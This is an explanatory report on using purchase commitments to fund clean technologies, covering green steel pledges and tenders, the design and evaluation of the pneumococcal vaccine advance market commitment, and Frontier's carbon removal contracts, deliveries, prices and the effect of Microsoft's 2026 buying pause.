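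Stegra's finances show how much firm demand a plant needs. Investors in a large metals project often require long-term contracts for more than half of its initial output. Stegra sold over half of its planned 2.5 million tonnes a year for seven years under binding agreements, and its public affairs director, Ola Hansén, called this critical to the final investment decision. To replace those contracts with pledges, the coalition's 27 steel buyers would have to take 1.25 million tonnes a year between them:

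1.25 million ÷ 27 ≈ 46,000 tonnes each.

Because the pledge covers 10% of purchases, the 27 companies would have to buy an average of about 460,000 tonnes of steel a year each, and all of them would have to choose Stegra. A second plant of the same size would need another set of buyers.

Binding contracts do not remove every risk. Stegra had to look for another €975 million in October 2025, partly because construction cost more than expected and government grants came late. But a project with contracts can at least show new investors that it has committed buyers, which is why Frontier, a group of companies buying carbon removal, signs contracts instead of relying on pledges.

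### The coalition's case for sending a signal

The coalition responds that pledges come before contracts and make them more likely. In *Over $16bn*, the Forum's president, Børge Brende, argues that innovators and investors need to see clear demand. The article predicts that the costs of clean materials will fall as their market grows, as happened with solar power. Delobelle (2026), in *Showing their metal*, gives a buyer's view from the truck maker Volvo Group: companies acting alone send producers conflicting signals, whereas a group can agree on one definition of clean steel and show that there is a market for it.

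The shared definition is probably the pledge's most useful feature, because a developer planning a plant knows what emissions level dozens of large customers want and does not have to design for each one separately. Purchasing staff may also feel free to consider a more expensive bid once their chief executive has made a public promise.

The signal looks weak, though, as a way to get plants built. LeadIT (2026), a group of countries and companies that tracks green steel projects, counted 15 new projects in 2021, the year the coalition began, and two in 2025. Expensive hydrogen and weak steel markets may explain much of the fall, and nobody knows how many projects there would have been without the coalition. The comparison with solar adds little support for pledges, because early solar farms in countries such as Germany received guaranteed prices for their electricity. In this respect they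 were more like a plant with a CCfD than one whose customers have made a pledge.

The coalition now accepts part of this criticism. *How suppliers in heavy-emitting sectors are turning barriers into breakthroughs* (Boussidan, Boero Vargas and Krishna, 2025), whose first author runs the coalition, states that demand-side ambition is not enough and that members cannot keep their commitments without more supply at workable prices. Suppliers interviewed for the underlying report say that without lasting purchase agreements, their projects have to rely on limited grants or charity. Boussidan and colleagues suggest standard contracts and pooled groups of buyers, among other remedies. The coalition's updated strategy, summarised in the World Economic Forum's Impact Brief, includes converting commitments into deals.

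### Turning pledges into one order

In a joint tender, several buyers combine their demand, publish a single specification and invite suppliers to bid for the total. If 20 carmakers each want 10,000 tonnes of near-zero steel a year, they can offer one producer an order for 200,000 tonnes a year. The tender produces a named supplier and a price, and the contracts that follow make the volume binding. Buying jointly also reduces each buyer's fear of paying for the first plant alone while its competitors wait.

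Freight customers have pooled their demand for cleaner shipping through the Zero Emission Maritime Buyers Alliance, which is separate from the coalition. In April 2024, the alliance announced that the carrier Hapag-Lloyd had won its first tender. Hapag-Lloyd offered to run ships in 2025 and 2026 on methane made from waste, with life-cycle emissions at least 90% below those of fossil fuel. The alliance expected its members to avoid at least 82,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent over the two years.

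The winning fuel was already on sale, so the tender enlarged a small market but did not create a new technology. The alliance aimed its next tender at fuels made from clean hydrogen, which need new plants. A joint tender for steel would be harder still. Container space is much the same for every customer, but a carmaker and a wind farm builder need different grades of steel, and a mill may not make both. Two years of orders would also be far too short for a steel plant, because lenders want something closer to Stegra's seven years.

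### Paying for clean steel made elsewhere

Certificates let a company pay for clean production even if the plant is far away. The producer sells its steel to a nearby customer as ordinary steel and separately sells the right to claim the lower emissions, an arrangement often called book and claim. The shipping tender used it, so a company could pay for the cleaner fuel even if its own containers travelled on another ship.

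Suppose the clean plant from the earlier example sells 10,000 tonnes of steel locally at the market price of €558. It needs €1,074 a tonne to cover its operating costs, so it also sells 10,000 certificates at €516 each. The carmaker buys the certificates and keeps buying all its steel from its usual mill. It pays the same €5.2 million premium as before, without moving steel across Europe or testing a new supplier's product.

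The local customer must then count its steel as conventional. If it also reports the lower emissions, two companies claim the same reduction. To prevent this, a registry has to record each certificate and cancel it once someone has used it. Delobelle considers safeguards against double counting essential for investors to trust the market.

The steel pledge already allows something similar for electricity. A producer can count clean power it pays for elsewhere on the grid, provided an independent expert confirms that the deal added clean generation. Steel certificates would need the same kind of test, because paying an existing plant for tonnes it would have made anyway does not cut emissions.

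The length of the contract matters as much as the accounting. A developer cannot finance a plant with certificates that the carmaker buys one year at a time, after the steel exists. But if the carmaker signs for 10,000 certificates a year at €516 for seven years, the developer can show a lender €36 million of contracted income.

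## Designing an advance market commitment, from the vaccine case

Members of the First Movers Coalition leave the price of clean steel to be negotiated later. That favours the buyer, because a producer that has built its plant cannot recover its investment by refusing to sell. An advance market commitment (AMC) settles the terms before the producer invests. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004 for diseases such as malaria. Donors first tried it with a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis.

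### Why the promise has to come before the investment

Economists call the producer's problem hold-up. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) model it as a bargain between a firm and a donor who buys for a poor country. All three had advised on the pneumococcal commitment.

Suppose a dose costs $1 to make and needs another $1 of factory capacity. The donor values one more dose at $2.50, so supplying it is worthwhile. But once the factory exists, the capacity money is gone, and the two sides bargain over the remaining $1.50, the dose's value minus the cost of making it. If they split this equally, the firm gets 75 cents towards capacity that cost $1. A firm that foresees this will not build. It will add capacity only for doses worth at least

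production cost + capacity cost ÷ the firm's share of the gains = $1 + $1 ÷ 0.5 = $3.

A donor that owned the factory would supply every dose worth more than $2, including the doses worth between $2 and $3 that otherwise never get made.

Now suppose the donor promises an extra 50 cents per dose and locks the money in an account so that it can't be used for anything else. The two sides then bargain over $2 per dose, and the firm's half just covers the cost of its capacity. If the donor could take the money back, it would treat each payment as a cost and bargain the price down to compensate.

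Another problem is that a real fund eventually runs out. A fund of $1.5 billion that adds $3.50 to the price of each dose can subsidize about 430 million doses. A factory making 50 million doses a year would use it up in about nine years, and one making 100 million in just over four, but the firm would collect $1.5 billion either way. If the unspent money earns interest, the fund gives a sole supplier no reason to build the larger factory. Kremer and colleagues therefore prefer to tie each firm's share of the fund to the amount it commits to supply. In their model, paying only for the full target quantity works even better, but the donor then has to know the right quantity, which depends on costs the firm knows better.

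### Products nearly ready and products not yet invented

A fixed fund can still encourage invention, because a firm deciding whether to do the research cares about the total payment. Suppose the research costs $600 million and the firm expects $200 million from ordinary sales after its other costs. It would lose $400 million, so it doesn't do the research. If it also expects to get half of a $1 billion fund after bargaining, the loss becomes a profit of $100 million.

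It is hard to specify a product years in advance. The donor can base the specification on trial results if a vaccine is nearly finished, but when the vaccine is still distant, a firm may find a cheap way to meet the specification without making a useful product. In the example, a useless product that met the specification would earn the firm $500 million with no research. The donor might even agree to buy it, since a deal with the firm is the only way to get any of the locked money out.

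A small payment by the country receiving the vaccine solves this in the model, because no country will pay even 20 cents for a useless dose. The firm then earns nothing from the useless product and $100 million from the useful one. Kremer and colleagues call this copayment a "kill switch".

A prize for meeting the specification is paid whether or not countries order the vaccine. It also usually pays once, at invention, so it gives the winner no further reason to build a large factory or sell cheaply. A patent rewards sales, but through high prices that shut out poor buyers. An AMC pays for each dose as countries order it.

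When a product is still distant, neither the donor nor the firm knows what production will cost, which helps the donor. A firm with a nearly finished vaccine may know its costs well and, if they are low, keep the difference between them and the price the donor pays. Kremer and colleagues show that supporting a distant product can even be cheaper, if avoiding this overpayment saves more than the donor must add for research.

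### The clauses to write

An AMC needs the same basic clauses whether it is for a vaccine, carbon removal or an AI safety tool.

| Clause | In the pneumococcal commitment | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Protection against the strains common in poor countries, in suitable packaging | Firms collect the money for a product designed for richer customers |
| Price top-up | An extra $3.50 or more on early doses, bringing the price to $7 | Firms expect to recover little more than production costs and do not invest |
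| Capped later price | At most $3.50 a dose under ten-year supply contracts | When the top-up ends, a sole supplier can raise the price for countries that rely on the vaccine |
| Volume | A share of the fund in proportion to the yearly supply promised | A firm builds a small factory and collects the fund slowly |
| Independent judge | A committee that rules on eligibility, after quality approval by the World Health Organization (WHO) | The funder can reject a good product to force its price down, or accept a poor one |
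| Expiry | Last awards in 2020, with supply contracts running to 2029 | Money stays locked up for a product that may never arrive or that nobody needs any more |
| User demand | Countries apply for the vaccine and pay at least a small part of the price | Donors pay for doses that meet the specification but that nobody wants |

An expiry date gives donors a way out if the product is no longer needed. For example, even an excellent malaria vaccine would be useless if genetic modification wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. But if the date is too early, firms that run late lose out. One supplier, the Serum Institute of India, had its pneumococcal vaccine ready only for the commitment's final year, five years later than planned.

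### How the $1.5 billion worked

In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. The WHO estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five each year. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, ran the commitment for 73 countries. The parties signed the legal agreements in June 2009.

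Gavi put the yearly need at 200 million doses. A firm that promised 30 million a year, or 15% of the need, therefore earned 15% of the fund, which is $225 million. At first the firm received a base price of $3.50 a dose plus a top-up of $3.50, so its share covered

$225 million ÷ $3.50 ≈ 64 million doses.

That is about a fifth of the 300 million doses it would supply over ten years. It sold the rest at the base price (the "tail price"), which could not exceed $3.50. If the base price had stayed at $3.50, the firm would have averaged $4.25 a dose over the whole contract, but the suppliers later cut their base prices to about $3.

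The $1.5 billion paid only for the top-ups. Gavi's 2019 annual report, *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*, records that Gavi sent UNICEF $448 million that year to buy the vaccine. Only $74 million of this came from the AMC fund, and the rest from Gavi's general budget. An organisation that copied the top-up without a funder like Gavi to pay the base price would have only a small part of the design.

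GSK and Pfizer each signed for 30 million doses a year in March 2010. After three more rounds of offers, the two firms had promised 165 million doses a year and earned $1.24 billion of the fund. The Serum Institute joined in 2020. According to Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the independent final evaluation, Gavi-supported countries received 1.16 billion doses between 2010 and 2020. The donors gave the remaining money, roughly $200 million, to Gavi's pneumococcal programme and to a similar fund for Covid-19 vaccines.

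Gavi estimated that more than 184 million children had received the vaccine with its support by the end of 2018. Coverage in the 73 countries had risen from 1% in 2010 to 48%.

### Where the figure of 700,000 lives comes from

The best-known estimate of the commitment's success is Gavi's projection that the vaccine would prevent over 700,000 future deaths by 2020. The estimate is the difference between the deaths expected without vaccination and with it. Gavi also expected 225 million children to have been vaccinated by the end of 2019, which implies about one death prevented for every 320 children vaccinated.

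Long-range projections of deaths prevented have varied widely. The commitment's stated goal was to prevent seven million deaths by 2030, but Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, a summary of a 2015 evaluation, put the number at just over three million.

More importantly, the 700,000 figure measures the effect of the vaccine. Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* credits all of those lives to the AMC, which would be right only if none of the children would have been vaccinated without it. But in 2006, before the donors made their pledge, Gavi had decided to offer the vaccine.

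Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, tried to isolate the AMC's effect by comparing the vaccine with one against rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. For both vaccines, they divided coverage in Gavi's countries by coverage worldwide. The pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world rate almost five years faster. If it had caught up only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. At three doses each and 0.063 years of healthy life gained per dose, the loss would have been

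67 million × 3 × 0.063 ≈ 12.7 million years of healthy life.

This is the best available estimate of what the AMC added, but it depends on a single comparison. Pneumococcal disease kills so many children that governments might have adopted the vaccine faster even without the AMC. The WHO had recommended the vaccine before the AMC began, and other programmes were promoting it. Gavi accepts that nobody can attribute the results to the AMC alone.

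The final evaluation found that few officials in the receiving countries knew much about the AMC. This is only limited evidence against the AMC, because it was an offer to manufacturers and could have sped up vaccination by increasing supply. Shortages were worse for the rotavirus vaccine, which the AMC did not cover.

The AMC could have been worthwhile even if it caused only a small part of the difference. If it caused a tenth, or about 1.3 million years of healthy life, the $1.31 billion in top-ups and $70 million for the extra doses at $3.50 would have come to about $1,100 per year of healthy life. That is below the $1,638 threshold at which the WHO's yardstick would have counted spending in these countries as highly cost-effective, but far above the $83 that Kremer and colleagues cite for the vaccine itself.

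### A late start on invention and a slow one on supply

MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the donors chose the wrong disease to test whether an advance market commitment could spur the invention of a vaccine. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but poor countries lacked it because of its price. Versions covering the strains common in those countries were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge.

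The final evaluation supports much of this criticism. The evaluators found no evidence that the AMC sped up the development of new vaccines, and the manufacturers they interviewed did not credit it with doing so. The AMC did encourage GSK and Pfizer to develop four-dose vials, which increased supply and cut the cost per dose. The two firms also invested about $500 million in capacity, though they had planned at least some of this before the AMC began.

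Supply still fell short of demand for years. Under the contracts signed in March 2010, GSK's full yearly commitment began only in 2012 and Pfizer's in 2013. Gavi's purchases rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 58 million in 2013, but some countries that wanted the vaccine still had to wait. Purchases reached 164 million doses in 2016. Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021) reports 139 million doses for 2020, down from 161 million the year before.

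Manufacturers later had to pay to store unsold vaccine because Gavi and UNICEF repeatedly forecast more demand than countries had. The AMC had promised a price, but sales still depended on when each country was ready to order. India, which has more children than any other Gavi country, started using the vaccine only in 2017, at first in five states. Letting countries decide whether and when to order protects donors from buying unwanted doses, but it leaves suppliers with much of the risk that an AMC is supposed to remove.

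### Was $3.50 too much?

Critics argued that $3.50 was well above the cost of making a dose. Kremer and colleagues reply that donors had to offer a price the firms would accept, which could be much higher than that cost, because a firm also has to pay for capacity and may fear that richer customers will demand the same discount. Even lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more.

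The economists also calculate how much risk of refusal would have been worth taking for a price of $2. If *h* is the number of years of healthy life that a dollar buys in some other health programme, the lower price is better only if the chance that the firms refuse is below

1.50*h* ÷ (0.063 − 3.55*h*).

The numerator is what the $1.50 saved on each dose could achieve elsewhere. The denominator is how much more a dose achieves than the best other use of the $3.55 it would cost, including the average top-up and delivery. If the other programme needs $1,638 to gain a year of healthy life, the limit is 1.5%, so even a small risk of refusal justifies paying $3.50. If it needs $150, the limit rises to 25%.

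This defence is good if the savings would have gone to ordinary health programmes, but much weaker if Gavi could have spent them on other cheap vaccines. At $100 per year of healthy life, the same formula gives a limit of about 55%, and few people would have put the risk of refusal that high. Kremer and colleagues themselves think at least one of the firms would probably have accepted less, since both kept selling after prices fell to about $3.

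The subsidy also did little to lower prices. If a firm cut its base price to $2, the top-up rose to $5, so the firm still received $7 for each early dose. It collected its $225 million sooner but earned no more overall. The evaluators blame this design, together with the Serum Institute's late arrival, for the weak price competition. Prices have since fallen, and Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) reports a vaccine at $2 a dose for low- and middle-income countries. Even so, only 67% of the world's one-year-olds had received three doses in 2024.

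### What the designers would change

Kremer and colleagues judge the pilot a success but think that faster tenders, lower copayments and wider eligibility could have saved more lives. By their calculation, dropping the 20-cent copayment would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of children vaccinated by 5%, even if the money could have bought a year of healthy life elsewhere for $150. India's full participation would have raised that number by about 53%. The copayment may not have been what held India back, though, and the final evaluation describes such national decisions as complex. Dropping the copayment would also remove the kill switch, but that matters less when doctors already know the vaccine works.

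How many suppliers to reward is a harder choice. Gavi reserved part of the fund for later entrants, which may have helped attract the Serum Institute and its $2 vaccine. But for a product that does not exist yet, the same policy shrinks the reward for whoever invents it first. Kremer and Glennerster's original plan concentrated the reward on one supplier and relied on the price cap to keep the product affordable. That requires a contract that can hold down the price and guarantee supply for many years.

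The economists also suspect that a more distant product would have brought larger benefits, but they see why politicians avoid one. Such a product may pay off only after those politicians leave office, if at all, while companies with nearly finished products lobby for support now. The economists suggest launching several smaller AMCs together, some of them aimed at quick results. This would also help with a problem the evaluators identified in the pilot, which aimed to speed up both invention and supply without saying which mattered more, and may have achieved less of each as a result.

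### Combining purchase orders with grants

The US government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, used both pull and push funding in 2020. It promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses, or roughly $20 each, payable only if regulators licensed the vaccine or authorised it for emergency use. Kremer and colleagues liken this to their ideal contract, which pays only for a specified quantity, and note that Pfizer signed while it still had much to invest. The programme also paid other developers, including Moderna, for trials and manufacturing before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. The pneumococcal commitment was also combined with push funding, as the Serum Institute received a substantial amount for its vaccine. In both cases, it is therefore hard to tell how much the promise to buy would have achieved alone.

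## Buying carbon removal before it exists at scale

Frontier, which buys carbon removal for a group of companies, also combines advance payments with promises to pay on delivery. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey founded it in 2022 as an advance market commitment (AMC), modeled on the one for the pneumococcal vaccine. They and the companies that joined them planned to spend $1 billion by 2030 on removal that stores CO2 for more than 1,000 years. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), only a dozen or so companies were working on carbon removal when Frontier was founded.

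### How Frontier chooses suppliers

Frontier's *Apply*, a guide for suppliers, describes two kinds of purchase. A start-up with promising laboratory results can seek a prepurchase, in which Frontier's buyers pay about $250,000 to $1.5 million upfront for tonnes the company expects to start delivering within a year or two. A company that has run a small pilot in real conditions can seek an offtake agreement, usually worth $10 million to $50 million, under which the buyers pay only for tonnes delivered. Most of Frontier's money goes to offtakes. A prepurchase is closer to a grant, since the buyers lose their money if the company fails.

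Reviewers examine the company's performance data, cost model and plan for measuring the removal, as well as the likely effects on soil or oceans. The method needs a plausible path to costing less than $100 a tonne and removing more than half a billion tonnes a year. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee a sale. Frontier also considers whether the team can deliver, whether the purchase would add variety to its portfolio and whether buying now would speed up the field.

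The criteria rule out forests, soil carbon and biochar (charcoal made from plant waste). Excluding biochar rules out most of the tonnes available today. Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal*, count 1.25 million tonnes of credits issued in 2025 for newer removal methods, 64% of them for biochar.

### What the contract says

Frontier's *Offtake agreement template* (2025) sets a quantity and a price for each year. Before deliveries begin, the supplier must agree a measurement protocol with the buyers and get the project approved by the registry that issues the credits. It must also hire an independent expert, normally an engineer, to confirm that the yearly targets are feasible. An outside verifier checks the project for the registry. The buyers pay for each tonne delivered and cover the cost of verification up to a limit.

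Suppose a plant expects to remove 100,000 tonnes a year and Frontier's buyers have contracted to buy 40,000. If the plant removes only 60,000, the buyers receive their 40% share, or 24,000 tonnes, and pay only for those. The supplier has to explain the shortfall but owes no penalty. The buyers can cancel only if deliveries fall below an agreed minimum. The supplier can delay the start once, by up to six months, without asking permission. Robert Höglund, a carbon removal adviser quoted by Latitude Media, thinks the terms are meant to help suppliers grow.

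In return for this leniency, the supplier must lower Frontier's price to match if it sells to anyone else for less before the project's financing is complete, unless the other customer is buying much more. The buyers also get the first chance to buy a share of the output of the supplier's later projects. If CO2 escapes from storage because the supplier broke the agreement, the supplier must replace the credits or refund the money.

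Most importantly for a company that needs a loan, it can use the contract as security, unlike a First Movers Coalition pledge.

### Following one deal, with Vaulted Deep

Vaulted Deep, a Houston company, pumps sewage sludge, manure and paper-mill waste into deep wells. The waste contains carbon that plants absorbed from the air as CO2, and much of it would return there if the waste rotted or burned. Frontier's buyers became Vaulted's first customers in September 2023 by paying in advance for 1,666 tonnes of carbon removal.

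Vaulted delivered all of those tonnes within months. A supplier at this stage can apply for an offtake by sending a short description of its team, technology and results. Frontier's *Offtake interest form* also includes a question for companies like Vaulted about where their biomass comes from. If the project passes the technical review, the two sides negotiate a price.

PR Newswire's *Frontier buyers sign $58.3M offtakes with Vaulted Deep* (2024) gives the terms they reached that May. Vaulted would remove 152,480 tonnes by the end of 2027, using three new wells, for

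$58.3 million ÷ 152,480 ≈ $382 per tonne.

To work out how much it has removed, Vaulted measures the carbon in the waste and subtracts the emissions from transport and pumping. Each tonne of carbon corresponds to 44/12 tonnes of CO2, because oxygen makes up the rest of the molecule's weight. For an invented batch containing 100 tonnes of carbon, with 60 tonnes of emissions along the way, the result is

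100 × 44/12 − 60 ≈ 307 tonnes of CO2, worth about $117,000 at the contract price.

Bush (2024) reported the first delivery under the offtake in October 2024. Vaulted had planned to deliver 18,321 tonnes to Frontier's buyers that year. Frontier (2025) told its buyers that Vaulted had delivered 12,000 tonnes, more than any other company in the field. Frontier's later figures imply only about 10,000 tonnes from all its suppliers in 2024, so some of Vaulted's tonnes probably went to other customers. Frontier's buyers therefore received at most two-thirds of the planned amount and owed at most $4.6 million instead of $7 million.

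Vaulted raised $32 million from investors in 2024. It later signed a 12-year contract with Microsoft for 4.9 million tonnes, 32 times the volume of Frontier's offtake. An AMC is supposed to lead to larger orders like this one, but this contract also left Vaulted heavily dependent on a single customer.

### Measuring something the buyer never receives

A buyer of carbon removal receives only a credit, which it cannot test the way a carmaker can test steel. If the measurement overstates the removal, the supplier earns more and the buyer can claim a larger removal, so neither has an immediate reason to object. Accurate measurement therefore depends on outside verifiers and on buyers' fear of embarrassment.

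Carbon removal is much harder to measure with some methods than with others. A direct air capture plant, which filters CO2 from the air with chemicals, can meter the gas it sends to storage. In enhanced rock weathering, a company spreads crushed rock on fields, where it slowly reacts with CO2, and has to estimate the removal from soil samples. Lithos, a Frontier supplier, spread 300,000 tonnes of rock in 2024 and expected it to remove 75,000 tonnes of CO2, but could deliver credits only after the rock had weathered and the company had sampled the fields.

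Frontier deals with this partly by discounting the volume it will pay for. If a supplier estimates 100 tonnes and the discount for uncertainty is 20%, for example, it could sell 80. Frontier also expects rock weathering will have to rely more on computer models and less on soil samples to scale up. This would cut costs but also remove some of the evidence that could show that the models are wrong. Johnstone and colleagues find few independent scientific assessments of how the newer methods perform in practice.

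Even Vaulted's simpler calculation depends on an assumption about what would otherwise have happened to the waste. If some of its carbon would have stayed in the soil for centuries, burying the waste removes less carbon than the formula shows. Frontier's rules exclude biomass that would have stored its carbon for a long time anyway.

### Five per cent delivered

According to Frontier's *Progress* (2026), the buyers had contracted to pay $679 million for 1,835,427 tonnes by October 2026, an average of about $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5% of the contracted amount. They had delivered more than two-thirds of that since November 2025, so deliveries are growing quickly from a very low base.

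The 5% is a poor measure of failure because many of the tonnes are not due yet. One supplier, Arbor, is due to deliver between 2028 and 2030. But Frontier (2026) told its buyers in January that many suppliers had faced delays or missed their contracted volumes in 2025. Some had trouble keeping equipment working as they scaled up, while others were waiting for verification or for a CO2 storage site to open.

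*Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) puts the market's overall delivery rate at about 3%, using data from the market tracker CDR.fyi. Excluding Microsoft and Frontier, the rate is 13%. The other buyers contracted 17% of the tonnes but received 90% of the tonnes delivered, largely because Microsoft and Frontier sign long contracts for plants that do not exist yet. Biochar, which is available now, made up 80% of the tonnes delivered in 2025.

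Direct air capture has the widest gap between contracts and credited removal. Buyers signed for about 1.1 million tonnes in 2024 and 2025, and registries issued credits for about 1,800 tonnes. Stephenson (2026) reports in *Canadian company delivers North America's first direct air capture carbon credits* that Deep Sky made the continent's first verified delivery in June 2026, to Microsoft and Royal Bank of Canada.

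### Have prices fallen?

For most methods, the answer so far is no. The prices and credits below come from Johnstone and colleagues, and the estimates for large-scale removal are from Frontier in June 2026.

| Method | Average price, 2024 | Average price, 2025 | Frontier's estimate at large scale | Credits issued in 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct air capture | $315 | $593 | $200–300 | 848 |
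| Enhanced rock weathering | $303 | $407 | $75–200 | 19,804 |
| Burning biomass for energy and capturing the CO2 | $245 | $364 | $60–200 | 363,142 |
| Turning biomass into oil and burying it | $337 | $362 | $60–200 | 37,031 |
| Making water more alkaline so it absorbs CO2 | $451 | $279 | $70–200 | 3,323 |
| Biochar | $132 | $136 | Frontier does not buy it | 793,796 |

Of the ten newer methods that Johnstone and colleagues list, seven rose in average price, two fell and one stayed the same. These averages are based on few published prices, so a single unusual contract can change them a lot. Higher prices also don't necessarily mean higher costs, since some early sellers may have charged less than their costs to win a customer, with investors covering the loss.

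The average price Frontier pays has not fallen either. Between November 2025 and October 2026, it added $101 million of contracts for 243,300 tonnes, or about $415 a tonne, compared with $363 before then. A change in the mix of methods may explain the increase. Rink expects each method to settle at its own price and doubts that the market is simply heading for $100 a tonne.

Frontier's forecasts also deserve some caution. In January 2026 it was increasingly confident that spreading ground-up rock to absorb CO2 could cost less than $80 a tonne, but by June its estimate was $80–120. Its entire estimated cost range for direct air capture is at least twice the $100 a tonne set in its own criteria.

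### Microsoft steps back

Microsoft has contracted to buy more than 36.4 million tonnes of carbon removal, about 20 times as much as Frontier, according to S&P Global, which also used CDR.fyi's data.

Rink puts Microsoft's share of all durable tonnes with a disclosed purchase up to April 2026 at 78.5%. CDR.fyi puts its share for 2025 alone at about 90%, as ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases* (2026) reports. ESG News' *Microsoft Pauses New Carbon Removal Credit Purchases* (2026) gives a range of 79–90% for all historical purchases, which appears to combine figures for these two periods. Both figures are shares of tonnes contracted, most of which have not been delivered.

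Microsoft's *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026) lists contracts for more than 78 million tonnes of carbon removal signed since mid-2023. The entries that involve storage for thousands of years add up to only about 30 million tonnes, and most of the rest comes from forests and soil.

On 11 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that Microsoft employees had been calling developers to tell them purchases were on hold. One source said the reason was financial. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It's Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026) quoted the company's sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, as saying the programme "has not ended". She also said Microsoft might adjust the pace or volume of its buying, which is compatible with a pause.

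At least three developers lost contracts they were negotiating, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026). At least one other developer was advised to check its existing contract in case Microsoft tried to end it. That was sensible advice if Microsoft's contracts resemble Frontier's template, because deliveries often run late in this industry and a missed deadline may give the buyer the right to end the contract.

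There is little sign that Microsoft has used such a right. One buyer told S&P Global that renegotiation was not widespread, and Deep Sky's delivery in June shows that at least some existing contracts continued. Giana Amador of the Carbon Removal Alliance, an industry group, argued in Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) that suppliers still have tens of millions of tonnes to deliver to Microsoft. That helps companies with contracts, but the rest have to find another customer, and more than 70% of the suppliers seeking finance in Rink's survey wanted it within three to six months.

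Microsoft has since resumed buying, but on a much smaller scale. In May it signed for 650,000 tonnes from the Danish company BioCirc (TechCrunch, *Microsoft's carbon removal plans aren't dead after all*, 2026), and in June it bought 36,920 tonnes from Alt Carbon, an Indian rock-weathering company (Singh, *Microsoft taps Alt Carbon in sign of India's growing role*, 2026). BloombergNEF counted 8.55 million tonnes of Microsoft purchases from January to mid-July, including forestry, about 80% less than in the same period of 2025 (*Microsoft Cuts Carbon Removal Buying by 80%*, 2026). The BioCirc and Alt Carbon deals make up only 8% of that total, and Microsoft signed several large contracts before the pause. It still accounted for nearly half of all transactions in 2026 (ESG Post, *Microsoft reduces carbon removal credit purchases by 80%*, 2026).

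Other buyers are growing but cannot fill a gap of this size soon. Rink calculates that purchases by companies other than Microsoft and Frontier grew by 151% a year from 2021 to 2025, or roughly fortyfold overall. BusinessGreen's *Google inks its 'largest ever' carbon and methane removal deal* (2026) describes a September agreement that combines rock weathering on Brazilian rice farms with cuts in the farms' methane emissions. But if one company buys 90% of the tonnes, its departure would shrink the market to a tenth of its size, however fast the other buyers were growing.

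The pause also exposes a weakness in voluntary demand. Microsoft had no obligation to buy removal in proportion to its emissions. Its total emissions rose by 25% in its 2025 financial year, mainly because it was building data centres, so it had more to compensate for when it cut back its purchases.

### The $915 million added in June 2026

Two months after the reports about Microsoft, Frontier's buyers committed another $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion. The announcement lists Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and the AI company Anthropic among the buyers. It does not mention Meta or McKinsey, which both helped found Frontier, though the list may be incomplete.

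Frontier plans to make about 10 to 15 large bets with the new money. If it spent all the money on them, each would receive $61–92 million, well above Frontier's usual offtake agreement. The contracts will last 8 to 10 years and can run as late as 2040, which should make it easier for suppliers to borrow. But with fewer, larger bets, each failure will affect a larger share of Frontier's portfolio.

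A supplier must now also show how public policy could sustain demand after the contract ends. That demand might come from a carbon market that accepts removal credits, industrial regulation or direct government purchases. Frontier will favour places that have passed such policies or seem likely to, in effect accepting that voluntary buyers cannot support the industry forever.

An earlier deal with the Swedish energy company Stockholm Exergi shows how private purchases can work alongside public subsidies. Frontier (2024) announced that its buyers would spend $48.6 million on CO2 that the company captures from a biomass power station between 2028 and 2030. They left the price per tonne open until the Swedish government had auctioned its subsidies. If a subsidy reduced the price from, say, $300 to $150 a tonne, the buyers would get 324,000 tonnes instead of 162,000 for the same money.

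The policy requirement protects Frontier from building plants that have no future customers, but it also steers money towards places where governments may have paid for removal anyway. It also depends on forecasts of politics ten years ahead. Rink does not expect policy to replace demand on Microsoft's scale between 2026 and 2028. Frontier's new money cannot replace it either, because at $370 a tonne it would buy about 2.5 million tonnes, spread over many years.

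### Is Frontier an advance market commitment?

The vaccine donors published terms under which any manufacturer could qualify. Frontier differs on most of the clauses.

| Clause | Frontier's version | In the vaccine commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Published criteria, but meeting them does not guarantee a sale | An eligible product could compete for a share of the fund |
| Price | Negotiated with each supplier | The same opening price for every firm |
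| Later price | Price matching for a time, and the first chance to buy from new projects | A cap on the price for ten years |
| Volume | A yearly quantity and a minimum in each contract | A share of the fund in proportion to the supply promised |
| Independent judge | Outsiders check the tonnes, but Frontier picks the suppliers | An independent committee ruled on eligibility |
| Expiry | 2030 for the original fund, up to 2040 for new contracts | Last awards in 2020 |
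| User demand | The companies that provide the money also receive the credits | Countries had to apply and pay part of the price |

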